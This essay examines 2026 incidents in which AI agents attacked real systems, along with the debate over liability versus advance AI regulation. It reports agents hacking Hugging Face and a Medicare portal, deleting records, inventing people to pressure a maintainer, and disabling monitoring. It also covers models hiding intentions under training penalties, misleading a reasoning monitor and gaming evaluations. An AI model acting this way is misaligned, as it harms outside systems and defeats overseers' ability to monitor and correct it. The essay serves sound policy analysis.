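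In Anthropic's tests, the instructions wrongly told its Claude models that they had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and deleted records. A third model stopped when it realized that its targets were real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what they wrote.

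AISI ran its test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Of these reports, only AISI's also counts the uneventful runs, but one in five isn't a normal rate of misbehaviour for Mythos 5, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind and some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules.

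The Medicare breach is different because nobody had asked for hacking. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent was asked to research medical spending and accessed both public and non-public files. The case shows that an OpenAI agent could end up hacking during an ordinary research task. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and it may be right about Claude.

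DeBardeleben argues that calling the Hugging Face agents "rogue" misplaces accountability, because they were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. People had chosen that goal, reduced the model's refusals and relied on containment that failed. This seems right about who should answer for the damage. It doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, since one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while others refused to take part.

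### A record without deterrence

Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid asked in *Deviant Machines* (2026) which theories of human crime fit this behaviour. They collected 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026 and had an accessible primary source, such as a developer's report or a victim's account. Each researcher coded every incident separately, and then they settled their disagreements. They compared the record with 11 families of theory and rated each idea as a fit, a partial fit or a breakdown. A breakdown meant that the idea required an assumption the record contradicted.

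Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that nothing in the record corresponds to classical deterrence, which depends on anticipating punishment. Some agents held back, but the reasons they wrote down weren't about penalties. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" and another that called it "off-task".

Routine activity theory fits these incidents better. It holds that a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The theory takes the offender's motive for granted, so applying it doesn't require deciding what a machine wants. In the Hugging Face case, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, and they had a way out of the test environment. Hugging Face's own security system detected the attack but didn't alert the staff on call. In AISI's tests, the maintainer acted as a capable guardian by refusing the code.

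Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that this proves little. An incident could enter their sample only if somebody noticed and disclosed it. The sample has no cases in which an agent had a similar opportunity and behaved well, so they can't say how common misbehaviour is or whether missing guardians cause it. They also accept that technical explanations, such as a flawed test or a model that has learned to cheat for a higher score, account for much of the same evidence.

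The selection of cases favours the theory that did well. A guardian who stops an agent early prevents an incident, so nearly every incident collected will be one in which guardians were absent or failed. An agent deterred by a threat would also leave no incident to collect, and none of the accounts mentions anybody threatening these agents with a penalty. The record is therefore weak evidence that threats don't work on AI agents. The simulated-town experiments, which did impose penalties, are better evidence on that question.

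The study's more useful finding is that penalties might produce what criminologists call "restrictive deterrence," in which offenders respond to a threat by changing how they offend instead of stopping. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized models in training for writing down bad intentions. The models learned to hide their intentions and kept misbehaving. This is a problem for Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal to deter software with penalties, at least if developers apply the penalties through training. Developers would have to keep the signals they penalize separate from the ones they monitor.

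### What the safeguards might have prevented

OpenAI and Anthropic both tested afterward whether their safeguards would have helped. OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily its agents attack systems outside a hacking exercise. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system, which scans agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

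A hundredfold reduction can still leave many incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs. If one run in a million led to a break-in, a billion runs would produce 1,000 break-ins, and a hundredfold reduction would leave 10.

An earlier alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The monitor also has to stay on, and OpenAI later reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

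Anthropic reran parts of its incidents with altered evidence. When it added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

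Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested a new monitor of this kind on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The filters on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's public models, would have blocked all three incidents.

These are the developers' own comparisons, and OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that each result comes from a bundle of measures in one setting, so none of them shows that a particular measure works. OpenAI, for example, changed the instructions and the surrounding software together. It also used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the investigation, which may make the claim about an earlier alarm look stronger than it would have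 been in July. The results suggest that safeguards matter a great deal, but they don't show how well safeguards would work against an agent that tries something new.

### What happened to the companies

The first demands on OpenAI came from the victim and the industry. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reports that AI executives also wanted more information, and that OpenAI promised a technical report. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, alongside an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

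On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Members of a Senate subcommittee sent questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Altman declined to attend a hearing on 30 September. OpenAI says the invitation arrived only the Friday before. The day before the hearing, AI executives at the White House signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", Roll Call reports. Members of Congress have also proposed the liability bills described earlier.

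California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then failed to cooperate with the investigation. It wants court-ordered changes, repayment of money that people lost, the profits from the alleged practices, and $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000. Counting violations by the number of people misled, for instance, could produce a far larger sum. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

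The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have fined OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents, and it isn't publicly known whether Hugging Face received any compensation.

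### Law, publicity or engineering?

Most of the safety changes came before the lawsuit. By 26 August, OpenAI had paused some of its training, put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to safety work. It had also begun to require monitoring of its more capable models during tests and much of their training. OpenAI says these changes caused significant costs and delays, which have probably hurt it more than any legal penalty so far. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August and has since described tighter monitoring, better-isolated test environments and new requirements for outside testers.

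Fear of a lawsuit may have contributed, since the attorneys general had already written to OpenAI. But OpenAI also risked being sued over any break-in back in June, and it still left its monitors off these tests and let a run continue after an alert. As at Boeing and Knight Capital, the prospect of paying for an accident didn't get the right people to act on the warnings.

AISI is a useful comparison because it is a government body with no product to sell and probably less to fear from lawsuits. It stopped the tests within an hour of its security alert, and it is now adding network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These changes closely resemble the developers', which suggests that much of the response was engineers fixing a fault once they had seen it. But AISI did face publicity, so the comparison can't rule out embarrassment as another cause.

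Publicity may have had more effect on how quickly OpenAI told victims. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had already made public. The Australian government didn't know about its breach. OpenAI had documented that breach internally by 12 August but didn't report it until 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The Hugging Face attack was also much more serious, so publicity is probably only part of the explanation.

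Legal power could be most useful for finding out what happened. OpenAI chose what to put in its reports, but a court can order it to hand over records. However, California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, which gives other developers a reason to publish less.

### Harm before release

Many advance rules for AI apply when a company releases a product, but most of these agents caused harm during training or testing. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government was harmed as a customer using a finished product.

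Reporting rules leave gaps too. A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its provision on deceptive models excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and applies only if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they discuss fall outside the law's definitions, though they leave the final answer to lawyers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. As Lemieux and Abouzeid read them, neither law requires the kind of account AISI gave, which included the runs where nothing went wrong.

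An AI agent that can reach the internet can harm outsiders before its release, much like a driverless car on a test drive. Uber's car killed a pedestrian before Uber had a finished product to sell. Advance rules can apply before release, as negligence law already does. California requires a permit for driverless test drives, and the FAA oversees test flights. Rules that start at release make sense for a program that can't affect outsiders until somebody buys it.

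A rule for testing AI agents would need to let the tests measure what they are meant to measure. It could require isolation and live monitoring, but requiring developers to keep their hacking filters on would defeat the purpose of the tests. Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

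## Should advance rules for advanced AI replace liability or accompany it?

The agent incidents of 2026 started an argument in Washington over whether Congress should write new safety rules for advanced AI or leave safety to the courts. Treasury Secretary Bessent argued for the courts before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). The following week he said the government wouldn't become a "liability shield" for AI companies, which he said "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

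David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, also wants product liability to discipline developers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes how he told the two companies to stop demanding an approval process that would override that liability. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that developers should pay for the damage they cause, but thinks this is no argument against regulation.

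### The case for relying on liability

If officials approve a model that later causes a disaster, the developer can cite the approval to shift the blame. Under liability alone, the developer knows before it builds anything that it will not have this excuse.

Sacks also suspects the companies' motives. The firms asking for rules are already at the frontier and can afford lawyers to deal with them, while smaller rivals may not be able to. The Decoder reports that Sacks earlier accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" over its support for a California transparency law. Possible self-interest is a fair reason to read a company's proposals carefully, but a rule that suits a company can still protect the public.

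The best argument for this side, which Weil also uses against certification, is that liability works even when experts disagree about the risk. Suppose some experts put the chance that a model causes a $1 billion disaster at 10%, and others at 0.1%. A $10 million safeguard that halves the chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm if the first group is right, but only $0.5 million if the second is. Legislators can't sensibly require the safeguard until they decide whom to believe. Under strict liability, they can leave the decision to the developer, who pays if it guesses wrong.

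But this means only the developer's estimate counts. A developer that believes the 0.1% figure won't buy the safeguard, however large the other experts think the damages would be. People who choose to build a risky technology are probably more optimistic about it than most, so liability may have the least effect on the developers who most need it. Compulsory insurance would help because the insurer would make its own estimate of the risk.

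Weil's argument also depends on strict liability, which American courts are unlikely to apply to AI without new legislation. In a negligence case about a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow with AI, asking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. The best argument for liability therefore requires changing the law, whereas Bessent and Sacks argue, according to Stanciuc, that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

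Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make developers liable for some harms their AI systems cause. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. The developer would have to pay if a victim proved that the theft would be a civil wrong had a person done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

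### The case for both

At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Hawley made the case to Marcus for relying on liability alone. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked why not just let people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. According to Marcus, Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

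Marcus's main example is aviation, which has both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former US technology official whom Marcus quotes, adds cars, drugs and finance. These examples show that the two can coexist, but they don't show that an industry needs both, because no similar industry has dropped one of them.

A better reason to use both is that each covers some of the other's weaknesses. In Shavell's model, it is best to use both when firms can't pay for all the harm or may escape a lawsuit, and AI developers often meet one of those conditions. An advance rule can also supply the evidence a lawsuit needs. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose model had attacked it, and a less capable victim might never have found out.

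The EU has the AI Act as well as strict liability rules for software, which apply from 9 December 2026. Constantin cites the liability rules to present Europe as having already made Sacks's choice, but because the EU has both, it is a better example of what Marcus wants.

### What the current rules require

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves to the developer | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
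| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A check against requirements such as accuracy and human oversight | How to meet the requirements | From December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside other products |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Reducing serious risks, securing the model and reporting serious incidents | Which safeguards to use | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
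| California's SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework, following it and reporting critical incidents | What the framework promises | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | What the framework promises | From January 2027 |
| US pre-release access | Nothing, officially | Whether to take part, officially | Framework finished in August 2026 but not published |

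The two state laws mostly require documents. A developer that promises little in its safety framework, and keeps that promise, complies with SB 53. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would also have regulated the model itself by barring developers from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that rule.

Documents are still useful. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and a victim has a better negligence case if they can show that a developer broke its own published promises. But that also gives developers a reason to promise less.

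The EU's rules have more force. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The higher of the two applies, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), so a company with €20 billion in turnover could have to pay €600 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson, asked about the OpenAI incidents in September, said the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases.

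So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

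Even the duty to report incidents has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that OpenAI didn't report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and hasn't said whether it told the EU about the Medicare breach. One possible reason is that nobody is sure how far the duty extends.

When the EU AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems take effect, they won't cover every AI agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a system counts as high-risk only if it is a regulated product, a safety component of one, or intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the courts. An agent that books fitness classes would probably not qualify, even if it could hack the booking system.

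Europe's clearest limit on AI output is much narrower. Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A regulator can write that rule because it knows exactly which output to prevent.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that this section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. It also includes Bessent's department among those designing the framework,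 so the administration isn't relying on liability alone either.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the public market. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the government reportedly approved a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, argues that no developer will treat such a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. Conner makes the same charge in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare.

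People with quite different politics agree. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation calls the order a de facto licensing regime, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

This experience is weak evidence against licensing in general. A licensing law normally sets published criteria and lets rejected applicants appeal, but this system appears to do neither. The experience does show that a government without a licensing law may improvise a licensing system when alarmed, which is a reason for Congress to write the criteria beforehand.

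### Approval before release or before training

Under a release gate, an authority tests a finished model and can block its release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one such plan would constrain developers only to the extent that the US government's testing centre had enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. The plan relies on private assessors, who would have to build their organisations from scratch. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent.

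Requiring approval before release would have come too late for most of the 2026 incidents, which happened while developers were still testing their models. Requiring approval before training would cover that period. The authority would have no model to examine, but it could inspect the developer's plans for isolating, monitoring and stopping the model, which are the safeguards that failed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Deciding who needs a permit would be difficult because computing power is an unreliable guide to a model's abilities.

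The International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of advance approval for AI, argues that the FDA's premarket process was designed for devices that don't change and so fits AI poorly. It also argues that regulators should wait for better information before they impose costs they can't reverse. Plans that authorise some updates in advance, like those the FDA already accepts, would reduce the problem of fit. The argument for waiting is good when society can repair the harm, but much weaker when it can't, because waiting may then allow permanent harm.

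An American approval regime would also face legal obstacles. Just Security noted in June that a president can't create mandatory licensing without a statute. Courts might treat a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as protected speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the question is open and that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections in case courts rule that way.

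### Agents that must refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed a more ambitious design mandate that would require developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, even when the user orders them to and would profit from it. The paper calls the alternative, an agent that serves its user regardless, an "AI henchman."

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains and criticises the proposal to give AI agents legal duties but no rights. People could still face liability when an agent breaks the law. For the most dangerous uses, especially in government, an authority would also have to certify the agent before deployment. Supporters think binding agents to the law is more democratic than having a company choose their values, because legislatures make the law.

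Letting claimants sue an AI agent seems legally feasible. In Spain, for example, claimants can sue an investment fund that isn't a legal person and collect from a separate pool of assets. An AI agent could have a similar pool. But a developer could put very little money in it, so the law would have to keep the developer liable as well.

Certifying that an agent follows the law is much harder, and nobody can do it yet. Compliance with some laws is easy to test, such as the ban on using a stolen password, but others require "reasonable care", and lawyers can argue for years about what that means. An agent that obeys only a law's wording may find a way around its purpose. Obeying the purpose takes good judgement about what the law is for, and Hernandez Delgado points out that this brings back the problem of teaching the agent values.

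As with road crossings, tests could miss rare failures even if everyone agreed on what counts as unlawful. An agent that completes 10,000 varied test tasks without breaking the law may still break it about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, if users gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would commit about 300 unlawful acts daily.

This calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work. Hernandez Delgado cites research in which models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour to pass it, and warns of "performative compliance". In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, models attacked real systems after writing that they were in a simulation. The toner-buying experiment showed that telling an agent to obey the law isn't reliable either.

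An inspector could already certify that a separate program blocks a short list of actions, such as logging in with a password the user never supplied. Blocking these actions wouldn't make the agent law-abiding, but it would prevent some of the worst things it might do.

Hernandez Delgado fears that a certificate without reliable checks would reward "the simulation, rather than the substance, of lawful behaviour". The reward would be largest if the certificate also protected its holder from lawsuits.

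### Should approval protect a developer from lawsuits?

Lawyers call such protection a compliance defence. In an ordinary American negligence case, meeting the regulations helps a company show that it took reasonable care, but a court can still find it negligent. Two Supreme Court decisions on medical products show when federal approval can give a company more protection.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The FDA had given the device premarket approval, its most demanding review. Federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a damages award would amount to such a requirement, so Riegel's claims failed. Patients can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's rules.

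The Court reached the opposite result for a drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost part of an arm after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by a risky method. A jury awarded her $7.4 million because the label hadn't warned strongly enough. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label. But the drug statute has no clause like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for permission. The Court added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that makers knew more about their drugs than the FDA did.

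The best argument for a compliance defence is that a jury sees the person a product injured but not the people it helped, while a regulator can weigh both. If a jury can punish the maker for a design the regulator approved, companies may keep useful products off the market.

The strength of that argument depends on the quality of the regulator's review. In an earlier case, the Court had refused to give the same protection to a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review assessed the device's equivalence to an older one rather than its safety. The FDA spent about 1,200 hours on an average premarket approval and 20 on a 510(k) review. It has cleared most medical AI through 510(k), so *Riegel* protects very little of it.

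No current review of general-purpose AI models comes close to premarket approval. The American pre-release framework focuses on hacking skills and gives the government at most 30 days for review. If taking part in that framework barred lawsuits, it could block claims over dangers that nobody had examined. SB 53 requires safety frameworks but doesn't require anyone to approve them. The RISE Act would protect developers from some suits in return for disclosure, without any official deciding that the product was safe.

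Developers also look more like Wyeth than Medtronic, because they can usually change a model without permission and they learn about new faults before any regulator does. A broad compliance defence would remove much of their reason to act on what they learn. With a complete defence, even a firm that could pay for all the harm it does would not reduce its liability by doing more than the rules require.

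A narrower defence could make sense once reviews improve. It could cover only the risks the regulator examined in the version it approved. It should also lapse if the developer hid something, because otherwise a company in Boeing's position would gain from playing down a new feature. This might satisfy Sacks, who objects to approval that replaces product liability.

### Harms too large for any later remedy

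The case for advance rules is strongest where a disaster would do more harm than any damages a court could collect would cover. Damages can't compensate people who have died, a developer can't pay more than it owns, and a bad enough disaster may leave no working courts.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing to deploy AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. In a simplified version, winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth nothing. Whoever deploys first creates a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000, an average loss of 200 each. The winner can expect −100 and the loser −200, so each would rather go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If each player lost 2,000 instead, the figures would be −300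 and −400. Going first would still be better by 100, so a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race.

In Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys first removes the incentive to race recklessly once it equals the two players' combined loss from a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could collect the penalty after an existential disaster, but argues that it would still deter developers because they can't know in advance whether a failure will be survivable. It could plausibly do so, but only up to the value of a developer's assets, which would be far too little in this case.

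A licensing rule, by contrast, can stop both developers at once, so neither falls behind by waiting. But it can't stop a developer in a country without the rule. Tan's result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If coming second still paid well, developers would have less reason to hurry.

Regulators may not recognise such a danger either. According to 高, a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The FAA misunderstood MCAS, even though it had far more experience with aircraft than anyone has with advanced AI.

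A regulator doesn't have to be very good at catching dangerous models to be useful. Suppose one new model in 1,000 would cause $1 trillion of harm, so that the expected harm from each release is $1 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so it would count the expected harm as at most $100 million. A review that caught only 30% of the dangerous models would prevent $300 million of expected harm per release. The review would be worth having if testing, delay and mistaken refusals cost less than that. If it caught only 5%, it would prevent $50 million of expected harm per release, and a long delay could easily cost more.

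Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth, and the answer depends on how much regulators can find out. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare for very powerful AI by keeping as many options open as they can. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more information about how developers use models internally. Governments could adopt these measures before anyone agrees on the size of the risk, and the measures would give regulators and courts better evidence about it.
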